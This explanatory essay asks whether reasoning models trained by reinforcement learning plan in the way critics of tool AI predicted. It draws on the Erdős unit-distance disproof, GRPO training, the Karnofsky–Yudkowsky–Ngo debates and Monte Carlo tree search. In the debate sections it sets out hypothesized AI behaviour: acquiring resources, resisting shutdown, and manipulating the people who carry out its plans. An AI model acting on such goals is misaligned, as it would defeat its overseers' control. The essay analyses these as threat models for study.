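# Do reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning plan in the way critics of tool AI predicted?

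## The question and the terms it turns on

Reasoning models are language models that developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length in writing before they give an answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and by 2026 such models were producing research mathematics. Their success has reopened an argument that began in 2012 over "tool AI", software that would work out the best course of action and show it to people without carrying it out. Critics of the idea held that any system able to solve hard problems must search through possible actions and judge them by their outcomes, and that this kind of planning is dangerous even in a system that only gives answers. Reasoning models do solve hard problems, but people disagree about whether they do it by this kind of planning.

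A proof from May 2026 illustrates the dispute. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that this number grows only barely faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture with an infinite family of point sets that have at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. By OpenAI's account, this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics or embedded in a program that searches through proof strategies. In a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, nine mathematicians give a verified and simplified version of the argument (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's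 coding assistant.

The text that the model wrote along the way reads like someone trying things out. One passage that Alon and colleagues quote begins with the possibility that the best point sets might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, moves to the idea that the degree itself could be a source of counterexamples, and ends: "Number fields deserve a closer look." Another line mentions possible "nuisances" with one type of tower of number fields that disappear with a different type, which the proof uses. Such texts can run to the length of a book. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) set a simple agent to work on another of Erdős's conjectures. The trials averaged 132,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning, and seven of the eight ended in a correct proof. According to Smithsonian Magazine, however, the unit-distance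 text that OpenAI published is a "rewritten summary" of the reasoning, and the company kept back the original output.

A second attempt at the same problem helps show why people can disagree about whether OpenAI's model planned. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a program that led Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro through 15 rounds of exploration, carrying partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next and using them to choose new directions. With internet access switched off, the run produced a 22-page draft built on the same central construction as OpenAI's proof. Anyone can point to the search in that system because people wrote the program that conducts it. Any search by OpenAI's model took place in the model's own text or inside the network, and people who agree on every fact about the proof can still disagree about whether to call that search planning.

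### Four meanings of "planning"

Some of that disagreement is verbal. The word covers at least four things.

*Search over candidates* means generating candidates, such as proofs, molecules or chess moves, and keeping those that score well on some test. When the candidates are actions or plans and the score depends on their predicted consequences, the search is *outcome-directed planning*, which is what the critics of tool AI had in mind. The clearest examples are textbook planning problems, where the task is to find a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal state. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, put 1,040 questions about such problems to language models and found that two separate abilities explained the scores better than one. Planning therefore seems not to be a single skill, even in this narrow sense.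 The first ability, checking whether an action is possible now and what it would change, improved with larger models and longer written reasoning. The second, judging which states are reachable at all and what must happen on the way to them, hardly improved. That second finding may not hold for the strongest systems, because the largest models tested have 27 billion parameters, which is small for 2026.

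*Look-ahead* means working out the likely later steps before choosing the present one. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact test for one form of it. A model is planning for a later word if the network already represents that word at an earlier position, and if suppressing the representation changes the next word and at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the output. In the paper's example, a rhyming couplet, a model can choose "rabbit" before it begins the second line and write towards it, or it can improvise and find a rhyme when it reaches the end. The test does not involve comparing candidates or any outcome outside the text.

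A system *steers to an outcome despite obstacles* if it keeps reaching the same result when conditions change, and its goal-directedness is the degree to which it does this. A thermostat is slightly goal-directed, since it runs the heating longer when somebody opens a window. OpenAI claimed something similar for written reasoning when it launched o1. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* reproduces a passage in which the company describes a model that learns through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes and to "try a different approach when the current one isn't working".

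A system has *goals about the world beyond the task* if it favours some states of the world over others even outside the task, and would treat the task as a means to them. A theorem prover with such goals would favour having more computers and a guarantee that nobody retrains it, because both lead to more theorems. The more alarming scenarios in the tool AI debate require both goals of this kind and outcome-directed planning. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far such planning brings these goals with it.

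A system can plan in one of these four senses without planning in the others. A program that shuffles circuit designs at random and keeps the fastest is searching without looking ahead, and a thermostat steers without searching. Yet people in this debate often switch between meanings, sometimes within a sentence. Nainani and colleagues begin by contrasting look-ahead with improvisation, and two sentences later they warn that hidden planning mechanisms could enable models to pursue unintended goals. That may be true, but choosing a rhyme six words early is not evidence for it. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude, from a model's failure on some textbook planning puzzles, that it cannot be dangerous in the way the critics feared. The later sections keep the four meanings separate.

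The unit-distance proof provides different evidence on each of the four. The published text looks like search, as far as an edited record can be trusted. It can't show whether the model looked ahead, because that depends on what the network computed before it wrote each word. A single success is weak evidence of steering, since testing for it would require blocking the model's usual route and watching what it did next. A theorem about points in the plane is no evidence either way about whether the model has goals in the wider world.

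Participants in the older debate also classified systems by what they do with their conclusions. A *tool*, in Holden Karnofsky's sense, works out and displays the best option but does not act on it. An *oracle* only answers questions. An *agent* chooses and carries out actions to bring about an outcome. OpenAI's model served as an oracle when it wrote its proof, but developers also run reasoning models as agents by connecting them to a web browser or a command line.

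### From predicting text to solving problems

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. It writes by predicting the next token, adding the chosen token to the text and repeating the process. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) describes learning to predict text, the first stage of training, as imitation, and explains its weakness on long tasks. A small mistake takes the model into a situation that its training texts cover poorly, which makes another mistake more likely, so errors compound over the task.

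The *chain of thought* is the text that a model writes for itself before it gives its answer. Researchers first obtained it by prompting, with instructions like "think step by step". It improves results on arithmetic and logic partly because the model can break a problem into smaller ones and refer back to intermediate results. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) caution that the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer and may instead justify it after the fact, which matters for any argument based on what a model wrote. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, prompting models such as the original GPT-4 to think for longer brought diminishing returns until laboratories applied reinforcement learning to the reasoning itself.

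Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model makes an attempt and receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An *episode* is one attempt, from the prompt to the final score. Nothing that happens after the score is part of the episode. The *verifier* is the program or model that checks the answer. A *verifiable reward* is a score from an automatic check that the answer matches, the code passes its tests, or a proof assistant accepts the proof. In a simple case, from the experiments in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), a program extracts the final answer to a mathematics problem and compares it with the reference by symbolic algebra. It returns 1 if the two are equivalent, and 0 if they are not or if it cannot read the answer.

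### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the first openly documented recipe for a reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). The recipe starts from an ordinary language model and uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method the company had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each answer against other answers to the same question.

Suppose the model samples eight answers to one problem and the verifier finds two of them correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.433. Each answer then receives an *advantage*, its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

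advantage = (reward − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

For a correct answer this gives (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and for a wrong one (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm applies the number to every token of the answer, making each token of the two correct answers more likely in its context, with a weight of 1.73, and each token of the six wrong answers less likely, with a weight of 0.58. To limit the change, it removes the incentive to move a probability far in one update and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy.

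*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the mean estimates how well the model can expect to do on that problem. A correct answer therefore gets a larger advantage on a hard problem than on an easy one: +2.65 if one answer in eight is correct, but only +0.38 if seven are. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of training can therefore only strengthen what the model already does some of the time.

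DeepSeek's real run was larger. To train the version called R1-Zero, the company sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, about 5.3 million answers in all. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The answers also grew longer, with more checking and more changes of approach, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. DeepSeek presents these habits as something the model developed by itself. That is true in that the model wasn't rewarded for them specifically, but the company also writes that the base model's training data included many answers generated by OpenAI's models and a good deal of written-out reasoning. The model may well have learned the habits by imitation, and reinforcement learning then selected the ones that earned more reward.

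The reward depends almost entirely on the final result. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) stress in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, that they placed no constraints on the reasoning process itself. A false start in a correct answer therefore gets the same +1.73 as the decisive step, and a sound lemma in a wrong answer gets the same −0.58 as the mistake. Over millions of episodes, a habit such as backtracking becomes more common if it appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. The exception in R1-Zero was small, a reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags. The finished R1 had a further reward for keeping to one language, and late in its training DeepSeek added learned models of human preference, one of which judged the harmlessness of the whole response, including the reasoning.

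*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a second model grades each reasoning step, but this method is fragile. In one set-up in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a model trained on such grades stopped presenting its answers in the required form, and its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent. Adding the reward for the final answer did not prevent the collapse.

The training program in this recipe already searches over candidates when it samples eight answers and strengthens the two that pass. In ordinary use, the finished model writes one chain of thought and then an answer, with no rival answers and no verifier. More computation at that stage (*test-time compute*) means a longer text, which Guo and colleagues contrast with tree search, where a separate program explores branching lines of play or argument. The formula makes it plain that training selects for outcomes,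 but it does not follow that the trained network itself selects among outcomes.

The typical published training method in 2026 still samples a group of answers, scores the final results and assigns the same credit to every token in an answer. *SAEPO* (2026) describes this method before proposing a finer division of credit. Developers now also train models on tasks that involve tools. In the search-engine experiments of *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, the queries receive no direct reward and affect the reward only through the final answer.

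## What the critics of tool AI said about planning and hard problems

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, developed the idea of tool AI while assessing the Singularity Institute, a small organization that warned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The institute assumed that AGI would pursue goals by acting on the world. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* and the emails that followed, argued over whether AGI had to work this way. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who shared the institute's worries, sided with the critics of tool AI.

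Karnofsky's model was Google Maps. The software considers several routes, scores each by such things as distance and likely traffic, and shows the driver the one with the best score. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings and get another, and nothing in the software turns the steering wheel. In an email of May 2011 Karnofsky wrote out a general version in a few lines of code. The program works out from the user's request a function U that scores outcomes. It then goes through every possible action a, predicts what would follow from a on the basis of a fixed body of data D, and keeps the action with the highest score:

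best action = the a that maximizes U(predicted outcome of a, given D)

Finally, it reports that action and its likely consequences to the user. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the action.

Karnofsky made the case publicly in a 2012 essay, and *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. He argued that a tool of this kind doesn't want anything. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong action first, but it isn't instructed to use its report to maximize anything, so he saw no reason to expect the report to be deceptive. The argument depends on programmers being able to separate the calculation from the execution. Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software met this condition and that AGI probably would too.

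He also guessed, in his emails to Tallinn, that researchers would build AGI by working out how human prediction operates and then running the same method on faster hardware. He wrote that trial and error could produce a superhuman chess player because a computer can simulate chess perfectly, but that producing a general intelligence this way would require an infeasible simulation of the whole world. This guess matters to the condition because anyone can see where calculation stops and execution starts in a program that people write line by line. A neural network isn't written that way, and its calculations may not happen in separate steps.

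Tallinn had two objections that do not depend on how people build the system. One was that somebody could easily attach a short "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best action and performs it. His example was a program that queries the tool for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that a tool this capable would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a greedy or malicious owner.

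The other objection was a test for anyone who thinks an oracle is safe. Suppose somebody asks it a hard question, such as whether P equals NP (roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check). Tallinn assumed that the oracle would prefer a future in which it has the answer, would contain powerful parts working towards that future, and might know physics better than people do. He asked what would then stop it from doing damage during the computation. Earlier in the exchange he had mentioned that it might turn the entire planet into computing hardware. Karnofsky replied only that the test sounded reasonable for somebody who feared their oracle was unsafe. The program in his own design has fixed data and no preference about the future, so the objection applies only if a system able to settle such questions would acquire such a preference.

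### Yudkowsky's reply: the answer depends on the search

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered the essay within months in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). One of his objections was to the part of Karnofsky's code that goes through every possible action. No real planner does that, because there are far too many actions. Google Maps, for example, doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky said he would build a route planner on a standard method called A*, or on a faster variant called weighted A*.

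A* finds the shortest route by always extending the partly explored route with the lowest g + h, where g is the length so far and h is an estimate of the remaining length that is never too high. Weighted A* uses g + w·h, with w greater than 1. This usually saves time, but it guarantees only that the route is at most w times as long as the shortest.

An invented example shows the difference. A driver can take the coast road, which takes 30 minutes to a junction and 70 after it, or the hill road, which takes 80 minutes to a junction and 40 after it. The totals are 100 minutes for the coast and 120 for the hills. The program estimates the stretch after the junction at 60 minutes on the coast road and 30 on the hill road. A* gives the coast a value of 30 + 60 = 90 and the hills 80 + 30 = 110. It follows the coast road to the end, finds a total of 100 and stops, because no other value on its list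 is lower. Setting w = 2 doubles the estimates, so the values become 30 + 120 = 150 for the coast and 80 + 60 = 140 for the hills. The program then follows the hill road, finds a total of 120 and stops. The two versions recommend different roads because they search differently, even though they have the same map and goal and can both add up the time of any complete route exactly.

Yudkowsky argued that this holds far more strongly for an AGI working on questions of every kind. Its answers would be good but not optimal, and they would depend on which answers its methods can easily generate as well as on its goal, so someone who knows only the goal can't predict what the system will propose.

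His second example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but there is no simple way to tell how many moves separate two positions. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. Researchers did this by studying the structure of the puzzle and writing software that searches better than a brain does, rather than by using the planning ability people are born with. Yudkowsky concluded that an oracle must be able to do original computer science research and write its own code if it is to beat humanity's best solutions. He added that people manage this without modifying themselves, so the oracle might not need to either.

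The example shows that hard problems call for search, and that the search may include inventing new methods of search. But a solution to the cube is a sequence of moves in a tiny closed world with known rules, and a solver can find one without predicting anything about people, computers or the programmers' plans for it. The argument applies to outcome-directed planning in the real world only when the questions are about the real world, as Karnofsky's were meant to be.

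Yudkowsky also listed four components of the imagined tool that he called "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet explained how they work. One understands what the user wants, another models the world well enough to predict the consequences of actions, a third selects a good plan without trying them all, and the last explains the plan to the user. An agent would need nearly all of the same components, and he expected tools and agents to look much more alike on the inside than on the outside.

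Yudkowsky's most specific worry was about the explaining component. If someone asks a chess computer why it chose a move, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check for themselves even that the protein will fold as predicted. The obvious remedy is to make the system prefer plans that users can understand, but then the system also optimizes its report to them. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine answers that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

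Yudkowsky didn't claim that any particular failure was certain. This failure requires a system that chooses its words for their effect on the reader, which a fixed display like that of Google Maps doesn't do. But he argued that a fixed display would be of little use for plans too complicated to follow.

### From search to agency

Neither side had yet explained why a strong search should turn into something like an agent, though Yudkowsky had suggested an explanation in 2008. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* quotes his argument that an AI that only answers questions still needs goals "in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky found this vague, since existing software gave intelligent answers without such goals.

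The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a fuller version in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered software whose user specifies only what counts as a solution and leaves the program to find one. The program might find something that meets the formal criterion but is nothing like what the user had in mind. It might also go wrong during the search. A program running a sophisticated search has to manage it by choosing what to try next and how to use its time and memory. If it does this intelligently, it may begin to make plans about its own work. Those plans could include getting more computers and preventing interruptions, since both would help nearly any search. A route planner isn't a counterexample, because its programmers wrote the rule that manages its search. Anyone who pauses it can predict its next step, even without being able to predict the route.

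The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose out to agents even if the tools were safe. His *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016 and later extended, makes an economic argument and one about intelligence. The economic argument is that people want things done, and a human who approves each action slows everything down. If human approval takes up half the time of each decision in a trading system, making the rest of the process infinitely fast only doubles its speed. Human approval may not add much safety either. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, victories increasingly came from human mistakes by about 2007, including slips of the mouse.

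Gwern's argument about intelligence is that agents are also better at working things out. A system that can choose its next observation learns more from the same number of observations than one that has to take what it is given. The same goes for choosing which examples to train on, which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute and when to consult a database. He adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always behave as a tool by doing nothing except communicate, so the set of agents includes all the tools, and the best member of a larger set is at least as good as the best member of a smaller one inside it:

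best performance of any agent ≥ best performance of any tool

This argument is correct but weak, as Gwern partly concedes. It assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile. The two sides of the inequality may also be equal, in which case agency adds nothing to intelligence. His examples from neural networks are better evidence, but they use the word "action" very broadly. A network that selects which part of a sentence to attend to is acting in Gwern's sense, and so is a reasoning model that writes another page before it answers. Neither needs to predict anything, or prefer any outcome, in the world outside the computation.

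Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), drew a different connection, between wanting things and completing long tasks. After language models had become popular, some people asked when the critics would admit that these models didn't seem to want anything. Soares (2023) replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects, and that these were two descriptions of the same fact. By "wanting" he meant only highly goal-directed behaviour, whatever goes on inside the system. He argued that unexpected problems keep disrupting long plans, so a system that completes them has to keep returning to its target.

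Soares acknowledged that the difference is one of degree. A chess program already has a little of this property, since it gets to checkmate however its opponent moves. He also claimed, with even less argument by his own account, that the target the system steers towards need not be the one its developers trained it for. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but they ended up wanting good meals and the admiration of friends, and then invented birth control. If an AI gets good at removing obstacles in general, and its target is not the intended one, people who try to shut it down are another obstacle to it.

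Soares admits that the definition makes the link between long tasks and wanting close to a tautology, so the argument depends mostly on the further claim. A system could reliably return to its target during a task and have no target afterwards. One reviewer of the post listed three ways its conclusion could hold without leading to disaster. The system might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other wants when they conflict. Its wants might work in a way that doesn't make betrayal attractive in unfamiliar situations. Or people might choose not to build systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

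### What Yudkowsky and Ngo said about mathematics

In September 2021 Yudkowsky debated these questions online with Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI researcher, while Soares moderated. The published transcript is the best record of what the critics expected from a system like the one that disproved Erdős's conjecture, because Ngo and Yudkowsky specifically discuss theorem proving. Yudkowsky asked readers not to present any point in the transcript as his main argument, since what he said depended on where Ngo disagreed.

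Ngo put forward a descendant of the tool idea. A system trained mainly to make predictions might understand the world much better than people do while lacking most of what people use to pursue goals. Yudkowsky answered with an abstract description of the problems that he thought intelligence solves. A solver looks for an input x, a function turns x into a result, and another function scores the result:

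find an x for which score(result(x)) is high

The input can be a chess move, a signal to a muscle or a paragraph of advice. Karnofsky's tool makes the same calculation before it reports, with the action as x, the prediction as the result and U as the score. Yudkowsky thought the danger came from the search, while Karnofsky had thought it came from carrying out the answer.

Yudkowsky also thought that skill at such searches would spread from one subject to another. In his example, a system that drives red cars well is close to one that drives blue cars well, even if it has never seen one. He suggested that proving theorems and manipulating people have more in common than they seem to, since people do both with brains that did not evolve for mathematics or engineering. Ngo drew the opposite lesson from evolution. He argued that it had constantly shaped people to survive and compete but had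 done very little to make them good at science, so a machine might surpass them at science long before it was any good at seizing power.

Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether a system trained only to prove theorems could become far better than people without any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky conceded that a "shallow" system might prove a result slightly out of human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, by memorizing a huge number of patterns from self-play and searching very deeply. He also said that a superhuman, non-agentic prover of formal theorems would plausibly be much easier to build than other powerful systems. He said reality might turn out otherwise, but his model of intelligence didn't require such a prover to be an agent. If a machine-readable proof could somehow save the world, he would have dropped other approaches and worked on that.

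Yudkowsky qualified this concession by pointing out that human mathematics is full of goals, since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. Somebody might build a mathematician whose neural network worked more like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but he thought it would still need "some Alpha-Zero-like outer framework" to direct its search. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, a separate tree search guides the use of a network. This prediction is more definite than most in the debate, because anybody who knows how a mathematical system works can say whether it has such a framework. It is less clear how to count a model that directs its own search in its chain of thought. Yudkowsky might say that training had put the framework inside the model, but the word "outer" suggests something separate from it.

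He also thought that the first AGI would not look exactly like GPT-3, partly because GPT-3 had no setting like MuZero's search depth. MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, plays better when its operators let it search deeper. He expected the system that "kills us" to be one that becomes more dangerous when somebody turns up a setting of this kind. He suspected that enlarging models like GPT-3 would not be enough, because their training did not find sufficiently deep problem-solving patterns.

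Ngo counted GPT-3 as some evidence for his side, since it could do various reasoning tasks while being "not very agentic". He said he would be significantly less optimistic in a world where nobody could train language models to reason without first training them on tasks in complex reinforcement learning environments.

Reasoning models only partly match that scenario. Reinforcement learning clearly improved their reasoning a great deal. But language models could already reason to some extent before it, and scored mathematics problems are hardly a complex environment. Training on long tasks with browsers, files and command lines is closer to what Ngo had in mind.

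### Why science seemed more dangerous than theorems

Ngo wanted to move from theorems to scientific research, including research on making AI safe, but Yudkowsky refused to treat the two alike. Ngo himself guessed one reason, that a computer can check a formal proof but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. Yudkowsky agreed and added two more. Scientists form hypotheses about the real world, so a system doing science has to model that world. They also design experiments, which means searching for arrangements whose consequences would distinguish one hypothesis from another. This search is already outcome-directed planning, even if the outcome is only an instrument reading.

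He thought a system that only analyses data collected by other people, such as the records of a particle collider, would be more dangerous than a theorem prover and perhaps less dangerous than an active scientist. He complained that he could think of no use for such a system that would be enough to save the world. This complaint reflects his wider view that somebody has to take a drastic step soon after AGI arrives to prevent others from destroying everything. Readers who reject that view can still accept how he ranked the tasks by danger.

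Ngo suggested that training could also limit how long a system pursues anything. An AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might be brilliant over that span but become incoherent after a week, as GPT-3 did in long texts. Yudkowsky considered such limits a sensible precaution but did not trust them. He cited Transformer-XL, a language model that had learned to use about 380 tokens of context and then coped with about 4,000, and said he wouldn't be surprised by another tenfold increase. Ngo wasn't surprised by the first increase but would have been a little surprised by a second.

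### Plans and planners

The second day of the debate turned to whether planning has to happen inside the system. Ngo asked where in a cat's brain to find the "consequentialism", Yudkowsky's word for choosing actions by their results. A cat doesn't obviously imagine several ways to catch a mouse and compare them. When it misses one, its brain changes slightly in many places, and those changes later produce better movements without any search at that moment. Yudkowsky replied that the cat's movements are all directed at the mouse because past success and failure adjusted them that way. He warned that someone could inspect every neuron for consequentialism and fail to find it.

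Training reasoning models is similar in this respect, since it strengthens whatever appeared in attempts that passed. The cat example therefore makes Yudkowsky's position harder to test. If researchers found no search inside a reasoning model, he could still say that the search had happened during training and that the model retained the results. On that view, researchers have to test the model's behaviour for steering instead.

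Ngo then offered a case close to Karnofsky's, in which a system writes plans for people to look at but never carries them out. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the system uses to pick the plans. If it designs a dangerous molecule, he argued, it makes little difference whether the system sends the sequence directly to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email. "What's consequentialist isn't the system that does the work", he said, but the work itself, because a plan that succeeds is a path through time to a particular result.

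Ngo refined the case by imagining a planner that receives a description of a hypothetical situation and a goal, and returns a plan that would work there. It reasons about consequences but isn't trying to bring any about. Yudkowsky agreed that this design was coherent and might be noticeably less dangerous, but he had practical objections. Training on hypothetical cases might not produce a system that cares only about hypothetical cases. A plan that would harm its readers in the imagined situation might also harm them in the real one. And anyone could turn the planner into the dangerous system Ngo had hoped to avoid, without changing anything inside it, by describing the actual world and calling it hypothetical. Soares thought that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a difference, but said that a single line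 of code would remove it.

This exchange between Yudkowsky and Ngo comes closest to the question about reasoning models. Yudkowsky showed that a good planner is easy to misuse and easy to turn into an agent, which was also Tallinn's objection, but he did not show that the planner has goals of its own. In Ngo's later summary, such a system does consequentialist reasoning "without itself being a consequentialist", because it doesn't choose what to say as a means to an end. In practice, they disagreed about what training would produce. Ngo hoped for systems that devote 99 per cent of their thought to the problem and 1 per cent to manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that for a system designing nanotechnology even 1 per cent would be lethal.

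In notes written after the debate, Soares restated the argument in terms of plans. He argued that a plan that reliably makes its owner rich must include ways to deal with competitors and bad luck, so it corrects course no matter who or what wrote it. He compared such plans to lasers, whose light all points in one direction, and contrasted them with the output of systems that memorize "zillions of shallow patterns". He predicted that these shallow systems would not be enough to save or destroy the world, but admitted that GPT had already surprised him.

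Neither man could say at what level of difficulty the danger begins. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, applies the argument to an oracle asked for a plan to cure cancer. The argument is that most plans that would work involve acquiring resources, and most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, so the hard part is finding a plan that isn't. A commenter, evidently Ngo, replaces "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. He says the argument plainly fails for chess, guesses that it fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, and grants it for the galaxy. Because the argument has the same form for every task, it can't by itself show whether it holds for curing cancer. Another commenter proposes that safety depends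 on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world, which would make proving the Riemann hypothesis safe even though it is very hard.

### The claims that evidence can test

Much of the debate is about systems more powerful than any that exist, but several of the claims apply to current systems. The list gives each of these claims, who made it, and how it relates to mathematics.

1. Solving very hard problems takes a search that cannot try every option, so the answer depends on the method of search as well as on the goal (Yudkowsky, 2012). This applies to mathematics.
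2. A mathematician built around a GPT-like network needs an outer program to direct its search (Yudkowsky, 2021). This is about mathematics specifically.
3. A system working on a hard enough question may try to gain resources or otherwise affect the world in order to answer it (Tallinn and Bostrom). This applies to mathematics, since Tallinn's own example was P versus NP.
4. Skill at one kind of hard problem tends to carry over to others, including problems about people and power (Yudkowsky, 2021). This applies to mathematics in a weaker form, because he expected the carry-over from theorem proving to be slower.
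5. A system that can act will be better at working things out than one that cannot, and users will prefer it (Gwern). This applies to mathematics where a model can choose what to compute or look up.
6. Work that involves modelling the real world and choosing experiments is more dangerous than proving theorems, and a superhuman theorem prover need not be an agent (Yudkowsky, 2021). This exempts mathematics, so a harmless prover would not count against him.
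7. A system that succeeds at long tasks in an unpredictable world will keep steering towards some outcome, which may not be the one its developers intended (Soares, 2023). This exempts mathematics in practice, because a proof has no outside world that interferes with it.
8. If language models need training in complex reinforcement learning environments before they can reason, there is less ground for optimism (Ngo, 2021). This concerns how a model learned to reason, whether about mathematics or anything else.

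## Game-playing programs as the model of planning

Both sides of the tool AI debate based their idea of planning on route finders and game-playing programs. Karnofsky used Google Maps as an example, and Yudkowsky used A*, chess computers and later AlphaZero and MuZero. These programs suited both of them because it is easy to see how they plan. Each has a model that gives the consequences of each action, a score for the results, and a search that selects which actions to examine. This let Karnofsky show that nothing in such a program carries out the answer, and Yudkowsky show how much the answer depends on the search.

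In A*, the model is a map and the score is the length of the route. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the rules of chess as its model, scored positions with a formula written by people, and searched through millions of continuations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, place it at the end of a long line of programs that combined explicit search with rules of thumb. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), adapting such a program to a different problem took a great deal of human work.

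Go has too many possible moves for a search like Deep Blue's. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who would win. Its networks first learned from the games of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, which has a single network and learned only by playing against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. MuZero also learned its own model of what follows from a move, so its search doesn't need the rules. Over two decades, learning replaced the hand-written formula, the human examples and finally the hand-coded model of the game, but all these programs still had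 a separate search.

### How Monte Carlo tree search works

AlphaGo Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree that starts from the current position and branches at each move. For every move in the tree, the program stores three numbers: P, the network's initial estimate of how likely the move is to be the right one; n, the number of times the search has gone through the move; and Q, the average evaluation of the positions the search reached through it. The program then repeats four steps.

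1. *Select.* Starting from the current position, the program follows the move with the highest value of the formula below, and does the same at each position it reaches, until it comes to one that it has not yet examined.
2. *Expand.* It adds the legal moves from that position to the tree.
3. *Evaluate.* The network processes the position once and returns a P for each of those moves and an estimate of who will win.
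4. *Back up.* The program includes this estimate in the average Q of every move on the path it took, and adds 1 to each n.

The selection rule is:

value of a move = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how strongly the program favours moves it has visited less often.

Suppose that c = 1 and N = 11. Move A has a Q of 0.5, a P of 0.6 and 10 visits. Move B has a Q of 0.4, a P of 0.3 and only 1 visit. The square root of 11 is 3.32, so the values are:

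A: 0.5 + 0.6 × 3.32 / 11 = 0.68

B: 0.4 + 0.3 × 3.32 / 2 = 0.90

The program explores B, although A has looked better so far, because it has visited B only once and so has little evidence about it. If the new position under B gets a poor evaluation of 0.1, B's average drops to 0.25 and its value to 0.60, so the program goes back to A, whose value is now 0.69. If the evaluation is 0.8 instead, B's value rises to 0.95 and the program explores it again.

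After 1,600 rounds, which took about 0.4 seconds during training, AlphaGo Zero chooses its move according to how many visits each move received. In serious play it takes the most-visited move. Training then adjusts the network to bring P closer to each move's share of the visits and the network's estimate of the winner closer to the actual result of the game. A better network makes the next search stronger, and that search gives the network better data to learn from. The final version trained on 29 million games this way.

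### Strong play without a search

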